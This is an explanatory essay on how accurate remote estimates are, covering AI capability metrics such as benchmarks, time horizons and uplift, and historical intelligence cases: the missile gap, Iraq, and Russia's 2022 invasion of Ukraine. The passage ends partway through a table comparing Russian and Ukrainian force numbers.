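# How accurate are estimates of AI capability and misuse made from a distance?

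## What a remote estimate is and how it is checked

A remote estimate is a judgement of what a person, state or system can do, made by someone who has not tested or observed it directly. A direct measurement is a test, count or observation of the thing itself, under stated conditions. Intelligence services have long relied on remote estimates because rival governments rarely let foreigners inspect their weapons. Many remote estimates are now made about artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers, companies and researchers need to know what AI systems can do and how often people misuse them, but most never test a system themselves. They rely on published scores, studies of older models, or experts who may not have tested the system either.

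Nobody checks most of these estimates. When someone does, we can tell how far off the estimate was and in which direction, and sometimes which step of the reasoning was wrong. But people check the estimates that mattered a great deal or already looked doubtful, so the checked cases are not a fair sample and probably make estimators look worse than they are.

### Four kinds of distance

"Distance" can mean several largely unrelated things. The most obvious is lack of access. An analyst who cannot examine the missile, factory or AI model directly works from evidence such as photographs, intercepted messages, defectors' accounts and a company's own announcements. American counts of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s began without direct access.

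An estimate can also be remote because it relies only on old information. Someone measured the subject, perhaps very well, but it has since changed, as when an army reforms. An AI company replaces its model within months, while a journal article on the earlier model is still under review.

An estimate can be remote even when the people making it have full access and fresh results. If the test setting differs from real use, the test can leave out whatever makes the real task hard. The US Air Force tested its intercontinental missiles by firing them from California at a lagoon in the Pacific. The wartime route ran over the North Pole, and no such missile ever flew it, so engineers had to argue about how far accuracy on the test route carried over to the wartime route.

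A remote estimator may also have no practical experience of the work, which is harder to notice from the inside. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins followed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found that nobody got one working from the published papers alone; those who succeeded had dealt in person with people who had already built one. The papers lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that its owner cannot fully write down. In an interview with The New Atlantis, Collins compared picking it up to becoming fluent in a language. Someone who had read every paper on the TEA laser would have thought it easy to copy, and could not have known that this was wrong.

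One person can be close in one of these senses and distant in another. The head of an AI company has full access to its newest model, but may not have written software for ten years. Each kind of distance also needs a different remedy. Better satellite images, for example, don't make up for an analyst's lack of experience in keeping a battalion supplied with fuel.

### From an observed sign to a predicted result

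Remote estimators seldom see the quantity they care about. They see a sign of it and reason onward, usually through four links:

1. the observed sign
2. the assumed capacity
3. the assumed use
4. the predicted result

An analyst sees photographs of a hundred tanks in an army's depot (the sign). The analyst assumes that the army can field a hundred working tanks (capacity) and that commanders will send them forward with crews, fuel and infantry (use), and concludes that the army will take a certain town in three days. With AI, the sign is often a test score. The reader assumes that the model can do the jobs that the test questions resemble (capacity) and that workers will hand those jobs over to it (use), and concludes that output will rise by some amount.

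Only the sign is an observation. Each later step is an assumption that depends on the step before it, so a mistake affects every step that follows. If a third of the tanks have no working engine, the figures for capacity and for tanks at the front are both too high, and the forecast for the town is based on those errors, however sound the analyst's views on tactics. People probably argue too much about the sign because they can look at it, while the assumption about use often gets only a sentence.

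Different kinds of distance cause errors in different parts of an estimate. Lack of access and old information mostly make the sign itself unreliable. An artificial test makes the inference from sign to capacity unreliable, because the score is real but does not show what the reader thinks it shows. Lack of practical experience tends to make the assumption about use unreliable, because outsiders generally don't know the obstacles familiar to people who do the job.

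### Scoring an estimate

The simplest score is the signed error, which is the estimate minus the outcome. A positive error means the estimate was too high. The signed error shows the direction of the mistake, but because it is in raw units, it doesn't show how large the mistake is relative to the outcome. An error of fifty missiles is large if the rival has ten and small if it has two thousand.

The ratio of estimate to outcome avoids this problem. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, 2 means it was twice the true figure, and 0.5 means it was half. The last two count as equally large errors because their logarithms are the same distance from zero. The ratio is undefined when the outcome is zero. It also makes little sense for quantities that can be negative, such as a change in working speed, where a predicted gain may turn out to be a loss.

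Careful estimators also give a range. Someone who states 90% ranges is claiming that nine in ten of them will contain the outcome. One miss therefore proves little, but a run of misses shows that the ranges were too narrow. Width also matters, because a range that excludes nothing will always contain the outcome.

An invented example shows how these fit together. An analyst wants to know how many artillery shells a foreign factory makes in a month. A satellite photograph shows eight halls. She assumes that each hall can make 500 shells a day and that the factory runs at three quarters of its capacity. She therefore estimates that it makes 90,000 shells in thirty days, with a 90% range of 60,000 to 120,000. Later, inspectors visit the factory and read its records.

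| | Analyst's figure | Inspectors' finding | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halls that make shells | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Shells per hall per day at full capacity | 500 | 800 | 0.625 |
| Share of capacity in use | 75% | 40% | 1.875 |
| Shells per 30-day month | 90,000 | 48,000 | 1.875 |

The signed error is +42,000 shells, the ratio is 1.875, and the range missed the outcome by 12,000. The ratio in the bottom row is the product of the three above it, because errors multiply when the estimated quantities are multiplied together. The analyst mistook three storehouses for production halls and underrated the machines in the others, but these two mistakes cancelled (1.6 × 0.625 = 1), so her figure for total capacity, 4,000 shells a day, was exactly right by luck. Suppose a defector had told her only the true output per hall. Her new estimate would have been 8 × 800 × 0.75 × 30, or 144,000 shells,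 which is three times the true figure instead of just under twice. Better information about one quantity would have made the estimate worse. The accuracy of a final number therefore doesn't show, by itself, which steps behind it were right.

A check tests an estimate only if it measures what the estimator had in mind. If an analyst estimated a factory's wartime output, a count from a quiet month does not refute her. The measurement itself can also be wrong. Collins calls one form of this problem the experimenter's regress. When scientists disagree about the right answer, they cannot use it to tell whether they did the experiment competently, and they may have no other test. Testing an AI model raises a similar problem. When the model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have known how to bring the ability out, a shortfall that AI researchers call the elicitation gap.

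### The measures that AI estimates rely on

Most evidence of AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare AI models. Much of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date. Benchmarks become less useful as these models improve, because once the best ones get nearly everything right, people can no longer use the scores to tell which is stronger.

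The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. However, a gap of, say, five points does not correspond to any particular task that one model can do and the other can't.

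A model's time horizon has a more concrete unit, the working time of a skilled human. It is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, though readers often take it that way. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter, because models fail more often on longer tasks.

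Uplift, one of the results at the far end of the chain, is the change in people's success or speed at a task caused by access to an AI system. It can be zero or negative. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare the groups. If 30 people in 100 succeed with access and 20 in 100 without (invented figures again), the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Both forms are in use and give rather different impressions, so it helps to check which one an estimate uses.

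Some of the people who estimate such results are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the best performers in a forecasting contest that an American intelligence research agency began funding in 2011. Superforecasters have shown skill in weighing evidence and assigning probabilities to events, but as generalists they usually have no practical experience of the work in question.

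### Confidence at a distance

Sociologists of science studied how distance affects judgement long before anyone needed to estimate AI capabilities. Their two best-known claims are both about how sure people are.

"Distance lends enchantment" is Collins's phrase, from *Changing Order*, and Collins and Evans (2002) explain why in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. The scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute form what Collins and Evans call the core-set, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups. They constantly hear one another's objections and are slow to become certain. In the short term, the most certain people are scientists in other specialisms, just outside the core-set. Collins and Evans give two reasons. Outsiders learn about the dispute from journals, colleagues and broadcasts, which condense and simplify it. And people who use knowledge rather than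 produce it mostly face yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund research on cold fusion, and small uncertainties don't help them choose. Once they have decided, they find it harder to maintain their remaining doubts.

The evidence for this is close observation of a few cases. *Changing Order* describes the copying of the TEA laser, the search for gravitational waves, and some experiments on the paranormal. Gina (2008), in *Certainty and the Public Understanding of Science*, summarises Collins's later study of two BBC television programmes. One was about the Shroud of Turin, a linen cloth bearing the image of a crucified man, and its editing made a slow test for blood look almost instant. For the other, a crew filmed physicists in Geneva as they searched for new particles, and their doubt showed on screen. They had five possible sightings of the W particle out of 1,000 million collisions,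 and the crucial step looked like a group of people declaring themselves confident. The programme still ended by announcing success. Gina objects that viewers may not forget all the earlier doubt just because the ending sounds certain, and asks for evidence that they do. The objection seems right, because Collins studied what the programmes showed rather than what audiences believed afterwards. His evidence about insiders' hesitations is therefore much stronger than his evidence about the public's certainty.

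Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are those who use it or are committed to it without making it. The makers have some doubts because they know what can go wrong. People who are alienated from the technology or back a rival have the most. When uncertainty is plotted across the three groups, the users are at the bottom of a trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology trust it most and that the ignorant fear it.

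The curve draws on MacKenzie (1990), *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate. It is based on 140 interviews with guidance technologists, military officers and defence officials, including the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Such people rarely give testimony, but what they gave has limits. MacKenzie recalled much later, in Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, that his interviewees in the nuclear weapons complex worked under secrecy rules with harsh criminal penalties and took care not to break them. The trough is also a sketch, because no one measured the confidence of the three groups on a common scale. The two claims are not independent either, since MacKenzie's 1998 chapter cites Collins's television study alongside his own work on missiles.

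Collins and MacKenzie also differ about people who are far away and hostile. In its simple form, Collins's phrase implies that certainty grows with distance, while MacKenzie's curve shows uncertainty rising again among these people. Part of the disagreement may be over what "certainty" means. Collins told Physics Today in *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that scientific work looks more decisively perfect, or more decisively wrong, from further away. On MacKenzie's curve, a campaigner who is convinced that a missile will miss counts as highly uncertain, though he is very certain in the ordinary sense of the word.

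In a later study, published in 2005, Lahsen disputes the trough because she takes it to imply that makers are the best judges of accuracy. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who deal with them, and found modellers who were less able than some users to spot their own model's faults. She also found it hard to say who was a maker and who was a user, because many groups at many sites contribute to one model.

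*Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) used 24 interviews and many documents to study models of livestock disease, chiefly those from the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. One of its comparisons fits the trough. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling projected what the outcome "would be" under different control measures, whereas a journal article on the same model said only that it could help to explore their expected impact. In a second comparison, which does not fit, a scientific paper claimed that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. The next year, a report for a government department, with one author in common, described results for single farms as too uncertain to be of much use. That author was equally close to the work both times, but the readership and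 purpose had changed, so the confidence a writer expresses depends on more than distance from the work.

Neither Collins nor MacKenzie compared anyone's judgement with an outcome, so their work doesn't show whether more confident people are less accurate. If it holds outside the cases they studied, it suggests that people at a moderate distance will state ranges that are too narrow. It gives no reason to expect their estimates to be too high rather than too low.

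Largely the same intelligence agencies first underestimated and later overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American and British intelligence underestimated the nuclear programme. Inspectors later found secret efforts to enrich uranium by several methods, including one that Western analysts had largely overlooked. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned the next month and found no stockpiles before the invasion of March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Part of the error came from a wrong assumption about how Iraq would use equipment it sought. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most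 of the American agencies thought they were for uranium centrifuges, but a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that they were for conventional rockets. The commission also found that the shock of 1991 had left analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again. Lord Butler's British review of 2004 likewise saw signs of overreaction to past mistakes, so the earlier underestimate contributed to the overestimate of 2002.

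## The missile gap: American estimates of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1969

American intelligence had made the same two errors about Soviet missiles a generation earlier, in the opposite order. Its estimates were far too high around 1960 and mostly too low later in the decade. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later a version of the same rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States had no working ICBM yet. Many Americans began to expect that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and the expected difference became known as the missile gap.

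The official figures came from National Intelligence Estimates. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted these with the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Joint Staff and the armed services, and any of them could record a dissent in a footnote. The estimates were secret, but the CIA and the State Department's Office of the Historian have since released much of the text, so readers can now see what the agencies were counting.

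### From possible missiles to probable launchers

In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), finished that December, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have its first usable force, up to 10 prototype missiles, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Their earlier estimate had been 1960–61, according to a CIA briefing note from the next day, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They also estimated that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. They counted only missiles that trained crews held at finished launch sites.

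By August 1958 the agencies knew of at least four and possibly six long-range test firings. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* they moved their date for the first ten missiles to 1959, which put the hundredth in 1960 and the five-hundredth in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy the missile. They based the dates on how fast they judged Soviet industry could build missiles and launch sites while the army trained crews. In a footnote they cautioned that 100 and 500 were arbitrary figures chosen to measure that capacity, not estimates of probable stockpiles.

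The 500 figure was not a forecast, and it would be unfair to score it as one. But on the same page the agencies wrote that Soviet planners meant to have a sizeable force as early as practicable. Despite the footnote, the two statements together amounted to a forecast. Even Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the missile gap in 1968, called the December 1957 estimate the greatest overestimate of the series.

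*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the agencies approved in February 1960, contains the first real forecast. The agencies expected 140–200 Soviet ICBMs "on launcher" in mid-1961, 250–350 in mid-1962 and 350–450 in mid-1963. They listed the total stock of missiles separately, at 175–270 for mid-1961. The distinction matters because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat, and because a launcher needs fuel stores, guidance equipment and housing, which are much harder to hide than a stored missile.

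The agencies had changed the question as well as the unit. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told a House committee in January 1960 that they now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do, rather than what it could do, as before. A week later, suspicious senators asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, why the basis for the estimates had changed. He answered that the agencies also had more evidence.

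The agencies did have some evidence, but nearly all of it was about testing. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected the Soviet Union to complete 30 to 40 test firings by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, which was evidence against a crash effort to put 400–500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the force that the agencies thought would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of crippling American bomber bases. To estimate the actual number, the analysts went back to factory output. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a classified history that the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter wrote in the early 1970s, explains that the low end of the range corresponded to the output of one plant and the high end to the output of two. Nobody had seen a deployed missile. Roland Inlow,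 who ran the CIA's missile branch, told Dulles that same February that the agencies had yet to identify any launch sites.

### Where the reasoning failed

Hyland's panel correctly estimated the weight of the missile (500,000 pounds) and of its warhead (6,000 pounds), and its estimate of the missile's thrust was only somewhat low. American radar and listening posts could follow the test flights, so the experts had something close to direct measurements of these characteristics.

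The agencies also estimated medium-range missiles well. The February 1960 forecast included 250 launchers for them by mid-1961, most for use against Europe. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the sites, the agencies estimated 250–300. The forecast number was about right, although they had wrongly believed that the missiles belonged to mobile units. Yet the same people, facing the same Soviet secrecy, were wrong about ICBMs by a factor of dozens, so lack of access cannot fully explain that error.

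The difference came mainly from an assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM widely. The missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was an excellent rocket but a poor weapon, because its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed enormous launch pads with their own railway lines. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Analysts in 1960 knew that the SS-6 flew well and that the tests continued, and they inferred that it would be widely deployed. But the Soviet space programme used the same rocket, and a government can keep testing a missile that it doesn't plan to buy in large numbers.

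There was also evidence against a large force. With help from American missile contractors, CIA analysts had worked out what a programme of 500 missiles would involve. Inlow put it at up to half a million construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody had seen any sign of activity on that scale. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the already known test range, and rated four others as possible. According to Parkinson and Potter, the analysts could explain the missing launch sites by saying they were in parts of the country that no aircraft had photographed, but they had no such explanation for the missing workers and factories.

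The Army's intelligence chief correctly argued, in a footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the estimate of August 1960, that his colleagues overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. He said that much of the direct evidence was negative and that they overestimated because they rejected it as insufficient. The majority held that a lack of evidence for deployment did not prove a lack of deployment. That is true, but the lack of evidence was still a reason to lower the estimate, and they hardly lowered it.

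Some of the estimators were uneasy. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note. It remained an unpublished draft, but the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) preserves it. Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that "we would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. He felt that the agencies had to give them anyway, because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts this sort of doubt among the people who produce a figure.

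### The services' dissents

The Air Force usually gave the highest figures. In February 1960 its estimate of 185 launchers for mid-1961 was within the common range, but its estimates of 385 for mid-1962 and 640 for mid-1963 were well above everyone else's. By August the agencies could no longer agree on a range, so they drew up three illustrative programmes. Dulles chose the one that reached 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force backed 700, and the Army and Navy backed 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff favoured a number between Dulles's and the Air Force's. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate.

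A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview by two retired CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, concludes that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The pattern of the dissents fits this conclusion fairly well, but it does not show motive, and there are exceptions. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet its estimates tended to be high. The Navy's estimates were low, although a high Soviet figure might have helped it argue for the submarines it was building to carry its Polaris missile. Their great attraction was that Soviet missiles could not hit many of them at once, as they could aircraft at an airfield.

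The CIA had interests of its own, as Bird and Bird partly acknowledge. The rules of the 1950s left most military intelligence to the armed services, and the CIA's work on missiles later helped it win a larger role. Apart from any interests, the Air Force also argued that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, not just deterrence. Interests may well explain some of the differences between the agencies' estimates, but they don't explain the error that all the agencies shared. Even the Army and Navy, in August 1960, expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, roughly twelve times the actual number.

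### What the U-2, CORONA and Penkovsky could show

The U-2 was a high-flying spy plane. In August 1957 it photographed the Soviet ICBM test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two days after the Soviet announcement. But its flights covered only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower allowed none for sixteen months of the dispute. Its photographs could prove that a launcher stood in a particular place, but not that there were none elsewhere. As Day points out in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts could go on assuming that there were large numbers of missiles in the areas it hadn't photographed. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile complexes, at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights ended.

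CORONA was the first successful series of spy satellites. Its early pictures took more skill to read than the U-2's because they showed much less detail, but a satellite could cover the whole Soviet Union. The first mission to return film, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined, but they didn't resolve any questions about ICBMs. A mission that December was the first to photograph an ICBM site, and the pictures improved during the following summer.

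CORONA satellite photographs let analysts count launch pads directly, because pads in the field looked like newer ones at the test range. Analysts could not tell from the photographs whether the building next to a pad held a missile or whether its crew could fire it. The launchers that mattered most in 1961 were at Plesetsk, the only operational SS-6 complex, but analysts firmly identified it as one only from photographs taken in 1962. CORONA lowered the estimate mainly because its photographs covered so many other suspected sites and showed no finished launchers there.

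Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the CIA and the British information that photographs could not. He contacted them in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. The following month the CIA circulated his report that the missile gap was a hoax. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was boasting of a large ICBM force that practically did not exist. Penkovsky also handed over thousands of pages of military documents and warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. But he was only one source, some of his information came from what senior officers had told him, and he had not counted launchers. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone was not enough.

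The estimate of 7 June 1961 came down only part of the way, to 50–100 launchers. Analysts had Penkovsky's report, and they knew from test flights that a second missile, the SS-7, was on its way, which made it easier to believe that the Soviet Union was skipping the first. They went no lower because they couldn't yet tell whether the lack of evidence of deployment was due to poor coverage or to how few launchers there were.

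Photographs from June and July settled most of that. By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, they reported three complexes they were certain of, all under construction for what appeared to be a newer missile. They cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10–25 launchers. The upper figure allowed for a few complexes they might have missed.

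The new evidence also improved the forecast. Each complex seemed to have eight launchers and to take about two years to build, or 18 months with practice, so any launcher ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961. For the high case, the analysts assumed eight complexes under way, four more to come and 25 existing launchers, for a total of 121 launchers. For the low case, they assumed six complexes under way, two more to come and 10 existing launchers, for a total of 74. They rounded these to a range of 75–125. The later count for mid-1963 was 91.

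### The size of the error

Parkinson and Potter give the number of Soviet ICBM launchers as 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The table compares successive estimates for mid-1961 with their figure of 4. The September 1961 figures are estimates of what already existed. The others are forecasts, except those of June 1961.

| Date of estimate | Agencies | Launchers in mid-1961 | Ratio to 4 |
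| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 35–50 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 46 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 | about 12 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 12.5–25 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | at least 30 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | near 1 |
| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 | 2.5–6 |
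| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | 12.5 |

Ratios this large partly reflect how small the true number was. The February 1960 forecast was 6.6 to 9.2 times too high for mid-1962 and 3.8 to 4.9 times too high for mid-1963, so the error shrank over time as a ratio. It grew in absolute terms, because the forecast was too high by between 136 and 196 launchers for 1961 and by between 259 and 359 for 1963. The Soviet Union did build a large force, but later than the agencies expected and with a different missile.

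The figure of four is fairly firm, although it does not come from Soviet records. Parkinson and Potter took it from American analysis of the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s, and Day also gives four. Counting rules make some difference. In September 1961 the agencies thought that the Soviet Union might fire a few missiles from the test range as well as from a real base, and Parkinson and Potter do not say whether their figure includes test pads. The February 1960 forecast was still far too high on any plausible count. It would have been 23 to 33 times too high if the right number were six, and 70 to 100 times too high if it were two.

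### How far the estimates caused the scare

Stoertz prepared his 1968 review so that the CIA director would have an answer ready for a new administration. In the talking paper, which is also in the CIA file, he argues that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it. He attributes the crisis to the Soviet surge in rocketry from the summer of 1957 and the public habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agencies made no such comparisons and did not publish their estimates. He calls the numbers themselves gross overestimates.

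The order of events partly supports him, since the alarm over Sputnik began before the December 1957 estimate. But the gap was the difference between American and Soviet missile numbers, and the agencies supplied the Soviet number, which nobody outside government could check. It reached the public through officials and leaks. Neil McElroy, Gates's predecessor as defence secretary, testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Dulles presented the February 1960 figures to the Senate in a closed hearing, and in July 1960, as Day recounts, he briefed John F. Kennedy on Soviet missiles while Kennedy was campaigning on the gap. With better estimates there would probably still have been a scare in 1957, but it is harder to see how it could have lasted until 1961.

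### The opposite error in the 1960s

Once they had satellites, the agencies were much better at counting existing launchers, but they had trouble predicting future numbers. *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) put Soviet strength at 80–85 ICBM launchers at the end of 1962, between the later counts for mid-1962 and mid-1963. It predicted "some hundreds" of launchers by 1967 and reported no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons.

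By about the end of 1969 the Soviet Union had caught up with the American total of 1,054 ICBMs, and it kept building. A 1972 estimate, held by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified records, put the Soviet force at 1,527 operational ICBM launchers on 1 October of that year. A forecast for 1967 cannot be scored against a count from 1972, and "some hundreds" is too vague to score anyway. The agencies may have been right about Soviet plans as of March 1963. If so, their mistake was to project those plans forward through a change of leadership and several more budgets.

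In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Foreign Policy, 1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter set out to refute the common belief that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress since 1962, with later counts. Most forecasts gave a range. The low end never exceeded the later count, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end exceeded it only nine times. If the forecasts had been unbiased, the middle should have been too high about half the time.

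The errors in the 51 forecasts are not independent, because secretaries repeated much the same view of Soviet aims from one year to the next, and a single wrong assumption could produce a long run of misses. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, Michael Nacht and others replied to Wohlstetter in the same journal over the following year, and the argument was largely about what his figures meant for the arms race. His series begins in 1962, so it leaves out the missile gap. With the forecasts of 1960 included, the record shows large errors in both directions.

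Whether American forecasts were too high or too low also depends on which weapons are counted. In 1963 the agencies thought that defences against ballistic missiles might become the largest new Soviet military programme of the next five years, and that the Soviet Union would probably build a reasonably effective system around 20 to 25 cities. It defended only Moscow. Fear of such defences helped to persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile, so an overestimate may have fed the arms race in the same years that forecasts of launchers were too low. Wohlstetter's result holds for the launchers and bombers he counted, and it refutes the claim that American forecasts were always too high. But it is weak evidence about whether American planners were overreacting, because they often bought weapons to meet a threat worse than the one they thought most likely.

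One reason the forecasts were low, according to *Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA's published collection of the estimates, is that the analysts had failed to recognise what the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. In 1963 they had written at length about the strain that arms spending put on Soviet investment and living standards. The strain was real, but the Soviet leaders built the missiles anyway. The low forecasts may also have been partly a reaction to the embarrassment of 1961.

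## The Russian army before and after February 2022

Sixty years after the missile gap, American agencies could count Russian forces almost in real time. In early 2022 they were counting the battalion tactical groups (units of about 750 troops with their own armour and artillery) gathering around Ukraine. On 5 February Stars and Stripes (2022) carried a Washington Post report that there were 83 of these groups, up from 60 two weeks before, and about 70% of what President Putin would want for the largest possible attack. Western agencies had been warning in public since late 2021 that Russia might invade. Many people nearer to the danger doubted it, including some European officials and many in Kyiv. The agencies were right about the invasion, which began on 24 February, but badly wrong about how the Russian army would perform.

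### What officials and analysts expected

General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told members of Congress on 2 and 3 February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, and that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers could die. These figures come from congressional sources cited in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. According to the assessments in the Washington Post report, the invasion could bring down the Ukrainian government within two days, kill or wound up to 50,000 civilians and create up to five million refugees. Just after the invasion began, Sciutto and Williams reported for CNN in *US concerned Kyiv could fall to Russia within days* that American intelligence had expected the capital to fall within one to four days, and still did.

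It is harder to establish how firmly officials spoke. Milley's "could" rules out very little, whereas the figure of one to four days was an actual expectation. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King said that officials had told senators "explicitly" that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The briefings were closed, so outsiders can't check his recollection. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had admitted in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight. He called this "a bad assessment on my part", according to Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022). In May he told senators that the agencies had never made a joint assessment to that effect.

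Analysts outside government were often more specific. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) quote one who thought Russia could devastate the Ukrainian army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes. Another thought the conflict could be "basically over in a day or so". The Economist suggested that Russia could perhaps drive to Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. CSIS itself had published a forecast in November 2021 that an invading Russian force would probably overrun Kyiv within hours.

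On the first day of the invasion, Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, less than ten kilometres from Kyiv, but they did not secure it until the second day, and by then the fighting had damaged it. Russian aircraft failed to disable Ukraine's air defences, and the ground forces struggled to stay supplied. By early April the Russian army had withdrawn from the whole Kyiv region. It did better in the south. At its peak, Russia held 27% of Ukraine, including what it had taken in 2014, according to the political scientist Peter Rutland in *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024).

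Kyiv never fell, so nobody can calculate a ratio of predicted to actual days until its capture. The predicted number of refugees was roughly right. By late April the United Nations had counted more than five million refugees, though they were fleeing a continuing war rather than a quick defeat.

### Counted equipment and performance in use

Cohen and O'Brien, both historians of war, think that analysts judged Russia by its equipment, its doctrine and the military reforms it had announced since 2008, and gave too little weight to supply, leadership, morale and Ukraine's will to fight.

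Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 items published between February 2015 and April 2022, mostly think-tank reports and commentaries, and articles in major newspapers and magazines. They looked for statements in prominent outlets and by acknowledged experts, and sorted them by their views on the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and the likely course of a war. They used no secret assessments. Forty-eight of the items came from two London institutes, the Royal United Services Institute and Chatham House. Cohen and O'Brien report a "remarkable degree of consensus" but don't count how many of the 181 predicted a quick Russian victory. They also say that between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the field, so the items are far from independent.

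Part of the trouble was which numbers people compared. The figures below are all in the study, except the ratios.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active troops, all services | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 |
| Russian troops at the border, against the Ukrainian army | 150,000–175,000 | about 150,000 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Russian strike force, against the Ukrainian army | at most 100,000 | about 150,000 | at most 0.7 |

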